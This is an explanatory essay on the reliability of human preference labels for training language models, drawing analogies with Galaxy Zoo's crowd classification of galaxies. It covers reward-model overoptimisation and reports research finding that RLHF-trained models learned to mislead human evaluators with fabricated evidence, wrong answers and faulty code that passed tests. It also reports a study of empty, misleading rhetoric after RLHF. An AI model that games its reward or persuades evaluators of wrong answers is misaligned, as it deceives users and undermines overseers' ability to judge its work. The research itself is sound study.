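Kagrecha and colleagues give a similar example, in which 60% of people approve of a traffic policy and 60% approve of an abortion policy, but a finer scale shows that people feel far more strongly about abortion.

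In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built reward models that can tell such pairs apart. They used MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair, and an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples the researchers examined by hand, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24%.

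Ordinary reward models did not capture these divisions among annotators. One trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the preferred response 1.57 points higher than the other when annotators agreed and 1.34 points higher when they strongly disagreed. When most annotators saw a tie, the difference was 0.86 points.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each reply a mean score *μ* and a spread *σ*, which describes how much annotators differ about it. The difference between two replies' scores then follows a bell curve with

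mean = *μ*(A) − *μ*(B)

variance = *σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)² − 2*ρσ*(A)*σ*(B)

where *ρ* (rho) allows for annotators giving similar replies similar scores. A difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares match the votes. The first pair in the table above comes from a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the second from 0.5 and 2.

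They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. In the next table, "accuracy" is how often the model gave the higher score to the reply an annotator chose. "Detection" is how often it rated a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than one annotators agreed on, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
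|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, trained on winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, trained on all answers | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Keeping the spread made disputed pairs easier to find but hardly changed how well the model predicted which reply people preferred. Training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote, which is equivalent to using the vote-count loss, improved neither detection nor prediction. In theory it should have learned smaller score gaps for disputed pairs, but it gave them slightly larger ones. This may be because disputed replies often differ noticeably in length or format, as replies do in clear wins. By contrast, a network can usually detect blur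 in a galaxy image.

Zhang and colleagues used the better detection to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge, by how divisive they were likely to be. Of the 50 most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether the chatbot should refuse, and the judge always favoured the reply that complied. A developer could remove such prompts or set a policy for them. The study did not test whether training a chatbot on the new scores would improve it.

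Work on soft labels since then has mostly concerned classification. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators regularly disagree, their distribution of answers is a better target than any one vote. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports that the share of arguments with unstated premises that its model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706 when soft labels replaced majority votes. Majority voting had relabelled many of these cases as containing no such argument, which helps explain the gain. The training objective also changed, so the labels may not explain all of it.

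*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels had less effect on how closely models matched annotators overall than on which comments they matched them on. The models scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher at detecting disputed comments than a simple method based on word frequencies. Soft labels seem most useful when majority voting erases a category that matters, or when the developer wants to find cases where annotators disagree. They are less useful to a developer who only needs to know which reply is more popular.

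### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can also get by with fewer votes by choosing which pairs people compare, as Galaxy Zoo did with galaxies through active learning. Liu and colleagues describe how to calculate how much information a new vote would add. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one reply beats the other, and to the square of the difference between the replies' features. The first factor is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one reply should win 95% of the time, so a vote on the even match adds about five times as much information if the features differ equally.

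Used alone, that rule could waste votes on pairs that people will always split over. Another rule picks pairs for which the model is most uncertain about the score gap, which is closer to Galaxy Zoo's search for galaxies on which versions of its network disagree. Some methods also choose the annotator. When two replies have equal scores, a careful annotator with a *β* of 3 provides nine times as much information as someone with a *β* of 1. When the score gap is 1 point, the careful annotator provides only about twice as much, because careful annotators nearly all pick the same reply.

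Liu and colleagues' survey explains these rules but gives no figures for how many labels they save. Savings like those in Galaxy Zoo's simulations are plausible while labels are scarce, but they depend on accurate estimates of where the reward model is uncertain. The detection scores above give some reason to doubt that its estimates are accurate.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

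If Zoobot overrates bars in blurry images, no galaxy becomes blurrier to get a higher bar score. A language model does change in response to its reward model. Overoptimisation can then develop as follows:

1. The developer trains the reward model on replies from the current language model. Most scores are roughly right, and some are too high or too low.
2. The language model writes new replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, so training encourages both.
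3. The replies gradually become unlike those the annotators judged. If longer replies were usually better in the original data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.
4. The reward model's errors grow on these unfamiliar replies. Its scores keep rising, while real quality levels off and then falls.

By itself, the second step makes the gains smaller than they look but doesn't make quality fall. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this reasoning to argue that a fall in quality must have another cause, which they mainly attribute to the reward model failing on unfamiliar replies.

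Their study was the first careful measurement of the effect. Human votes would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

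They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's scores rose and then fell with both methods, following

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from its starting point. The constant *α* sets the early gain, and *β* (unrelated to annotators' reliability) sets how quickly errors offset it. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies. Choosing from about 22,000 replies raises *d* to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues found their best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed that it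 predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, results were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model, though the researchers thought this might depend on their training settings.

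More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

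where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula fitted their experiments closely, including those with noisy votes. Increasing the data tenfold supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 3%. Their proof assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the replies' quality, so active choice might do better.

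Both studies treat a large reward model's judgement as the truth, so they measure only how far a small model departs from it and leave out mistakes in the human labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that such mistakes are a second source of overoptimisation, because a reply can appear to be what people want when it isn't.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this second problem using human evaluators. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

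The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

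| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and used all their time on the questions, so they had not become lazier.

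In a later investigation, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the cause. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy but perhaps not all of the original result. They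 did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, although about 30% of the programming problems had also lost text.

Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately limited the judges' information, because real evaluators often can't check everything. But since the effect depends on judges having no access to the evidence, the study can't show how often ordinary RLHF produces it. The original study also found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. Together, the results suggest that training encourages correctness when judges can check an answer, but otherwise encourages persuasion.

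*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, but on a test about shopping advice the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Evaluators can therefore be more satisfied with replies that inform them less well.

### Cautious scores, several models and fresh labels

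One remedy is to make the reward model cautious about replies that it can't judge well. Liu and colleagues describe subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = score − *λ* × uncertainty

Suppose one reply scores 4.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and another scores 3.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If *λ* (lambda) is 1, their cautious scores are 2.5 and 3.2, so training now favours the second reply.

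The penalty must reflect how uncertain the reward model's score is. Zhang and colleagues' *σ* measures how much annotators disagree, so subtracting it would favour bland replies that nobody minds. A developer can estimate the uncertainty in the score by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. This helps if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from annotators who trust confident answers, they will give the same wrong score and the penalty will be small.

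Developers can also average several reward models' scores or use the lowest. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried both in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* while testing a third remedy, collecting fresh labels on the language model's new replies. They ran four rounds of labelling and training with a small language model, again using a larger reward model in place of people.

Fresh labels helped considerably. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below its starting level. By the fourth round, the score stayed above that level even when the trained model had moved far from the starting model. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one, although averaging and taking the lowest score both worked better with larger reward models.

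The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was safest. Models that had already overoptimised often did not recover when training continued with better rewards.

Gao and colleagues had predicted that fresh labels would help. By their formula, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds adds *βd* ln *k* to the gain, if the constants stay the same from round to round. Fresh labels reduce the damage from unfamiliar replies, but not from the ordinary noise that the second step of overoptimisation selects for.

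Galaxy Zoo also retrains its network on new votes, but a survey contains a fixed set of galaxies, so each round of votes leaves fewer that are unfamiliar to the network. When a developer trains a model on preference labels, each round of training changes the model's replies, so the developer needs labels on the new replies for as long as training continues.

Fresh labels also help only if the annotators can see what is wrong. Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge gave the true score by definition. Most evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted the false arguments, and new labels from annotators who did the same would have rewarded the model for writing more of them. To label such replies correctly, developers need judges with more time, better evidence or a way to test the answer.

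### What accuracy on held-out votes guarantees

Researchers usually test a reward model on votes they kept out of its training. High accuracy on those votes is good evidence that the model will predict how the same kind of annotators will vote on the same kinds of replies, but little evidence of how well it will judge the replies that the language model writes after training.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a strange phrase that the reward model scores far too highly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a reply, so the flaw can lower accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who generates 1,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of generating at least one reply with the phrase, and will then keep a reply that contains it. Reinforcement learning can also make the phrase common.

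Held-out tests are still useful for comparing reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that models with the same held-out loss were about equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or more data. But as with Zoobot, such tests can't reveal mistakes that the voters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished language model with new human judgements, prompts designed to expose faults, and separate safety tests.

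Astronomers face a mild version of the same problem when they search millions of galaxies for the strongest predicted bars, because the network's mistakes will be overrepresented at the top of the list. They can check the first hundred images and discard the mistakes, and the search doesn't create new mistakes.

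## What people without expert training can judge

New labels can correct a reward model only if annotators can see what is wrong with a reply. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers agreed closely with professional astronomers after a few minutes of teaching, but astronomers had designed the task to need very little training. Developers can't always design such a task for judging an AI's replies.

### What the volunteers had to learn

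Professional astronomers sort spirals into classes from Sa to Sd, according to how tightly the arms wind and how large the central bulge is. They also distinguish ellipticals from lenticulars, which have a disc but no spiral arms. Lintott and colleagues did not ask volunteers to make either distinction. The "elliptical" button covered both ellipticals and lenticulars, and the spiral buttons recorded only the direction of the arms.

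The remaining categories were simple enough to teach with a few example pictures, and the team used a quiz to check that volunteers had understood them. To pass, a volunteer had to classify at least 12 of 15 galaxies correctly. Someone clicking the six buttons at random would have about one chance in eight million of doing so. Passing was weaker evidence of skill than of not guessing, because the team had kept only galaxies on which its own members agreed. A person who could recognise 80% of these easy galaxies would pass about 65% of the time.

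### Volunteers and professional astronomers

Lintott and colleagues compared the volunteers' weighted "clean" sample with three professional lists. The first, MOSES (Morphologically Selected Ellipticals in SDSS), came from the galaxies that Schawinski's group had inspected by eye. Fukugita and colleagues published the second in 2007, after three experts had placed each galaxy on a scale from elliptical to irregular. The third was Longo's list of spirals and their directions.

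| Professional list | Galaxies examined | Also in the clean sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSES | 48,023 | 19,649 (41%) | Volunteers called over 99.9% of the MOSES ellipticals elliptical |
| Fukugita | 2,275 | 1,300 (57%) | 92% of the volunteers' ellipticals were ellipticals or lenticulars |
| Longo | 2,834 | 2,498 (88%) | Spiral direction matched in 99.6% of cases |

Volunteers and Longo disagreed about the direction of only 10 spirals. Lintott and colleagues rechecked these and found that Longo's list was wrong every time. A professional working alone sometimes records the wrong answer, but when dozens of people vote, one person's mistake is nearly always outvoted.

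The largest difference was that MOSES had rejected 1,676 (13%) of the 12,534 galaxies in the clean sample that it had covered and volunteers called elliptical. The Fukugita list suggests that these galaxies had visible discs. Apart from lenticulars, nearly all the volunteers' doubtful "ellipticals" on that list were Sa spirals or borderline cases, which have visible discs. Astronomers are reluctant to call a galaxy with a disc elliptical, but the instructions to volunteers never mentioned discs. Galaxy Zoo 2 later put the word "disk" into its first question. MOSES was also meant to be a very pure sample, so its makers had reason to be strict.

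The high figures also depend on which galaxies the comparison includes. The clean sample's 80% threshold excludes the galaxies that people disagreed about. Among all 15,729 MOSES ellipticals, about 90% received most of their weighted votes for "elliptical". That is still good, but volunteers missed about one in ten, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the clean sample. Longo's spirals were an easy test too, because he picked galaxies that looked clear to him.

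Labels are more accurate when more of the volunteers have to agree. Lintott and colleagues (2010) used the distance correction to estimate the improvement. With the 80% threshold, more than 70% of galaxies were in groups of similar galaxies where blurring had caused essentially no wrong labels, compared with about 20% under a simple majority. However, the stricter threshold left many galaxies unlabelled.

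### Finer details in Galaxy Zoo 2

Galaxy Zoo 2 was a harder test because it asked about finer details. Willett and colleagues compared its votes with the largest expert catalogue, in which one astronomer had classified all the galaxies. The table covers disc galaxies that were not edge-on and had enough votes.

| Bar in the astronomer's catalogue | Galaxies where most volunteers saw a bar |
|---|---|
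| Strong | 94% |
| Intermediate | 80% |
| Weak | 32% |
| None | 6% |

Volunteers rarely reported a bar that wasn't there. When Willett and colleagues inspected the galaxies in the last row, they found that nearly all of them did have bars, which the expert had missed. Volunteers more often erred by missing weak bars. The only example on the site showed a bar crossing the whole disc, which may have taught people to ignore shorter ones. Volunteers found many more weak bars once Galaxy Zoo offered "weak bar" as an answer.

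Even the old votes contained much of what the expert knew, but a majority vote discards that information. If astronomers instead count a galaxy as barred when at least 30% of volunteers see a bar, they catch 97% of the strong and intermediate bars and 75% of the weak ones.

Volunteers also missed many rings close to a galaxy's centre, perhaps because the example picture didn't show how large a ring could be. They called about 700 lenticular galaxies smooth, even though the question now mentioned discs. Most of these were featureless galaxies seen face-on, which are hard to tell from rounded ellipticals. Better instructions might help volunteers find rings, but would probably help less with discs that are barely visible.

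Experts differ over such details as well. In EFIGI, a catalogue by 11 astronomers, 42% of galaxies have a bar if "barely visible" bars count and 17% if they don't. All 11 astronomers first classified the same 100 galaxies so that the project could adjust for their individual habits.

The volunteers lacked expert training, but experts had chosen the questions and examples and written the instructions. Volunteers did worst where this preparation was inadequate.

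### When numbers can replace training

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each is right with probability *p*. With 39 voters, the majority is right if at least 20 are:

P(majority is right) = sum, for *k* from 20 to 39, of C(39, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(39 − *k*)

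Here C(39, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The table gives the results for different values of *p* and numbers of voters.

| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 39 voters | 399 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 55% of the time | 57% | 73.6% | about 98% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 26.4% | about 2% |

According to the jury theorem, adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate if each voter is right more than 50% of the time, and less accurate if each is right less often than that. A majority vote of nine people who are each right 70% of the time is as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time. Matching that expert would take about 160 people who are right 55% of the time. No number of people who are right 45% of the time would be enough, and asking just one of them would be more accurate than taking a vote.

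Galaxy Zoo had more than two buttons, which makes the condition easier to meet because the right answer only has to be more popular than each wrong one. If 40% of people choose the right answer and the rest divide evenly among five wrong answers, it beats each of them by 40% to 12%.

The theorem assumes that everyone is equally accurate on every item, but people can do badly on some items and still have a high average. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on six questions out of ten and 30% of the time on the other four. A single annotator is right 69% of the time on average. A majority vote of 39 annotators gets almost all the easy questions right and almost all the hard ones wrong, so it is right only about 60% of the time. Adding annotators makes the results worse here, even though their average accuracy is well above 50%.

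In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Single judgements were right 75.1% of the time. If five people judged independently with that accuracy on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from an average of 5.5 judgements per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so some sentences must have misled many people at once.

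### Mistakes that anyone could spot

Many wrong labels in preference data are not caused by a lack of expertise. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked each label in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, against eight leading reward models. All eight models agreed with the label in 37% of comparisons, only one to three agreed in 19%, and none agreed in 7%.

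Reward models are not experts and make mistakes too, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the labels were wrong. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 of the comparisons and explain their choices. Of the original labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, the researchers judged 64% to be plain mistakes. In one comparison, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys.

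Nobody needs training to judge that pair, so more votes or more careful annotators would fix such labels. When the three new annotators disagreed, only 2% of the cases were due to plain mistakes. Most were due to different standards or priorities, or to matters of taste. Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the dataset automatically. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original.

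Careful people without specialist knowledge can label a text well when it contains everything they need. In three studies of text labelling, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found no sign that attentive non-experts disagreed with the original experts more than they disagreed with each other. Experts also struggled with difficult texts, and agreement between them fell from 93% to 60% on those where language models disagreed.

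Users can also judge code well if they can see what it does. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site where people compare programs written by rival models. Two programmers with over five years' experience ran the code from 470 conversations and chose the better program without knowing the users' votes. One agreed with the users 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as the two agreed with each other (83.2%). However, people who visit such a site probably know more about programming than most, and using a program for a few minutes may not reveal a security hole.

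### Judgements that need knowledge

Medical answers are harder to judge, because a false statement can look just like a true one. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged 44% of the model's answers to have low accuracy. Members of the public rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors', and said they would probably follow the advice. People are probably no better at recognising false medical claims now, although language models have improved greatly since the study.

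In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people gave uniformly favourable ratings to medical answers from three chatbots. The ChatGPT answers that five physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for the lay people to understand. An annotator who favours clear answers could therefore choose less accurate ones. The pattern did not hold for every chatbot, and the groups were small.

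Choosing the better of two answers can be much easier than finding the errors in them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, and their agreement was 0.943, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less about factual errors (0.486), which the beginner found in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. When one answer is clearly better, people's preferences may be reliable but still not show whether either answer is safe.

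Patients sometimes distrust a chatbot's replies to medical questions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients judged chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. On general education, they trusted the chatbot and the physicians about equally. On medical decisions, they gave the chatbot one of the two lowest ratings for trustworthiness 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians. Lay judgement therefore varies even within medicine, so a developer can't assume it will be good or bad without testing it.

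Lay people can share a mistaken expectation about the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) discusses a study that asked lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions about contracts. Lay people tended to think courts would enforce unfair terms that nobody had really agreed to, while the professionals were more sceptical. If two chatbot replies differed on that point, most lay annotators might choose the wrong one. Asking 39 of them would then make the wrong label more likely, as in the last row of the jury table.

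Legal writing can also impress people for the wrong reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that when AI models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, their judgments looked valid at first glance even to the examiners. The examiners praised the models' style but gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions. Confident wording has a similar effect on ordinary annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that a text's assertiveness affected how many factual errors people thought it contained.

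Crowdworkers and experts differed widely even on empathy, which seems to need no training to judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups on 21 aspects of empathic messages. The typical agreement was only 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21. The experts applied definitions that the crowd had never studied. Part of the gap may come from how the annotators understood the question, as it did with galaxies that had faint discs.

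### Judgements that need time

Experts can fail too if checking takes longer than they have. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions from fields in which they had published. The researchers included 143 hidden test claims, 120 of which contained inserted errors. The specialists classified only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have been right 84% of the time, so the specialists must have accepted many false ones.

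The specialists knew the subject and knew the task contained hidden tests. But verifying one claim can take hours of searching through papers, and a report may contain hundreds. Hiring more specialists would be difficult because few people know any one of these fields well enough.

A developer can use this difference to decide which annotators to hire. Several ordinary annotators should be enough to identify replies that ignore the question or contradict themselves. Judging an answer about drug doses takes medical knowledge, and judging a claim about the research literature takes time to look it up. Before paying for more votes, the developer can check that single annotators do better than chance on a few gold-standard items of each kind.

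### Choosing better judges

Asking people whether they are experts is not a reliable way to find experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers. Local students of English scored 80.8%. The crowdworkers may have understood "expertise" to mean speaking English well, so a short test would have been a better filter.

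Practice can also help. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers after several rounds of work, single judgements without AI help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. This gain was larger than the original gain from majority voting, though some of it may have come from weaker raters leaving.

Tools can turn a judgement that needs expertise into one that needs only observation. The clearest figures come from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tested AI judges on pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty. Without tools, one strong judge chose the correct program only 38% of the time, probably because GPT-4 had written the faulty ones in a style it tended to rate highly. Letting the judge run code raised this to 72%. Adding votes makes a majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half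 the time, so running code moved the judge into the range where more votes help. People should benefit from running code too, although the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### AI help for human judges

An AI assistant can search for evidence much faster than a person, but people may simply accept its verdict. Jain and colleagues first measured how accurate an AI fact-checker was alone. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, a higher share than the crowd's majority did. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, however, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowd's majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

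The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on these 280 sentences. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages helped most. When the AI's own verdict was correct, this raised the accuracy of single judgements from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

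In a larger follow-up, the majority answer among people who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining their answers with the AI's brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Part of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Once the raters had more experience, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict with its confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

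The specialists in *DeepFact* also became more accurate with AI help. They first answered on their own. Where an AI disagreed, they saw its answer and reasons, then decided whether to change the label. In the first round, the AI was right about 73% of the time, and the specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%. By accepting the AI's argument, they corrected their answers on 22.4% of the test claims and changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 2.8%. Two more rounds with stronger AI checkers raised accuracy to 90.9%.

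All three rounds of review took about half as much expert time as the original labelling. Returning to the same claims several times may itself have helped, but the specialists did better than both their own first answers and the AI's in the first round. Judging a specific objection with evidence attached seems much easier than searching a long report for errors.

This approach works less well when the fault is that a reply leaves something out, because a person without medical or legal knowledge may not know what should be there. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), students read about a court case and then described it from memory to ask for legal advice. Law students included 86.6% of the legally important details and other students included 68.1%, although their descriptions were similar in length.

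*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges when it tested whether they could recognise incomplete medical answers. They scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who used them to find 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to pay clinicians to read more than 90% of all answers. It may be cheaper to have clinicians write down in advance what a good answer must include, as physicians did for HealthBench's rubrics.

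## Whether there is a correct answer to recover

Expertise, time and tools improve a judgement only if it can be right or wrong. Some galaxy labels have no single correct answer, and many preference labels depend on facts. This weakens the sceptical argument that galaxy labels meet this condition and preferences don't.

### Facts, hidden features and conventions

The direction in which a spiral galaxy's arms wind, as seen from Earth, is a physical fact. Astronomers can check it with a sharper picture or with software that traces the arms.

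Whether a galaxy is a rotating disc is also a physical fact, but even a very good picture may not show it. A disc seen nearly face-on looks round, and without spiral arms it can be mistaken for an elliptical galaxy. Astronomers can instead measure how its stars move. Starlight looks slightly bluer when the stars are moving towards us and slightly redder when they are moving away, so an instrument that analyses the light from many points can map how a galaxy turns.

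The ATLAS3D project did this for 260 galaxies without clear spiral arms, all within about 137 million light years. For each one, Emsellem, Cappellari and colleagues (2011), in *The ATLAS3D project*, calculated

λ = sum of (*F* × *R* × |*V*|) / sum of (*F* × *R* × √(*V*² + σ²))

For each point in the galaxy, *F* is the brightness, *R* the distance from the centre, *V* the stars' average speed towards or away from us, and σ (sigma) the spread of their speeds. λ (lambda) is near 1 when the stars circle together and near 0 when they move in random directions. It would be 0.71 if *V* and σ were both 100 kilometres per second everywhere, and 0.10 if *V* were 20 and σ were 200.

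A galaxy counts as a "fast rotator" if λ is above 0.31√ε, where ε (epsilon) is 0 for a galaxy that looks circular and increases the flatter it looks. For a slightly flattened galaxy with an ε of 0.16, the cut-off is 0.12.

Classified by appearance, 68 of the 260 galaxies were ellipticals and the rest were lenticulars. Emsellem and colleagues found that 66% of the ellipticals and 86% of the whole sample were fast rotators. *The ATLAS3D project* (2012), a later paper in the series, reports that the motions of fast rotators typically differ from those of an ideal disc by only 2–4%.

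The viewing angle explains much of the confusion. *The Atlas3D project* (2014), which studied the galaxies' true shapes, estimated that the thickness of fast rotators is on average about 0.25 of their width, compared with 0.63 for slow rotators. A disc that thin, tilted 30 degrees from face-on, has an apparent height of about 0.88 of its width, so it looks rounder than a typical slow rotator seen from the side.

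The difference matters because fast rotators probably had fairly quiet histories, while slow rotators formed through violent mergers (*Viewing galaxies in 3D*, 2016). Earlier surveys had found a substantial share of ellipticals even in the emptiest regions of space. When Cappellari, Emsellem and colleagues (2011) sorted the ATLAS3D galaxies by rotation, slow rotators made up at most 2% of galaxies in such regions, so many of the earlier "ellipticals" there were probably discs.

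Neither Galaxy Zoo's volunteers nor professionals could have avoided this mistake by looking more carefully. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the label means. It is correct to call a featureless disc seen face-on "smooth and rounded", but wrong to call it "not a disc". Measuring rotation can also miss discs, since 4 of the 36 slow rotators contained two discs turning in opposite directions, whose motions partly cancel.

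A better picture could reveal a faint bar in a galaxy, so astronomers can check for one by collecting more light. They can also work backwards by making a clear picture worse, as the Hubble project did with artificially dimmed images of nearby galaxies. Willett and colleagues give the example of a galaxy whose vote fraction for "features" fell from 0.90 to 0.225 over five versions. The drop measures what the dimming hid, but the initial 0.90 also comes from volunteers' votes. If volunteers had misunderstood the question, they could have given wrong answers about the clear picture too.

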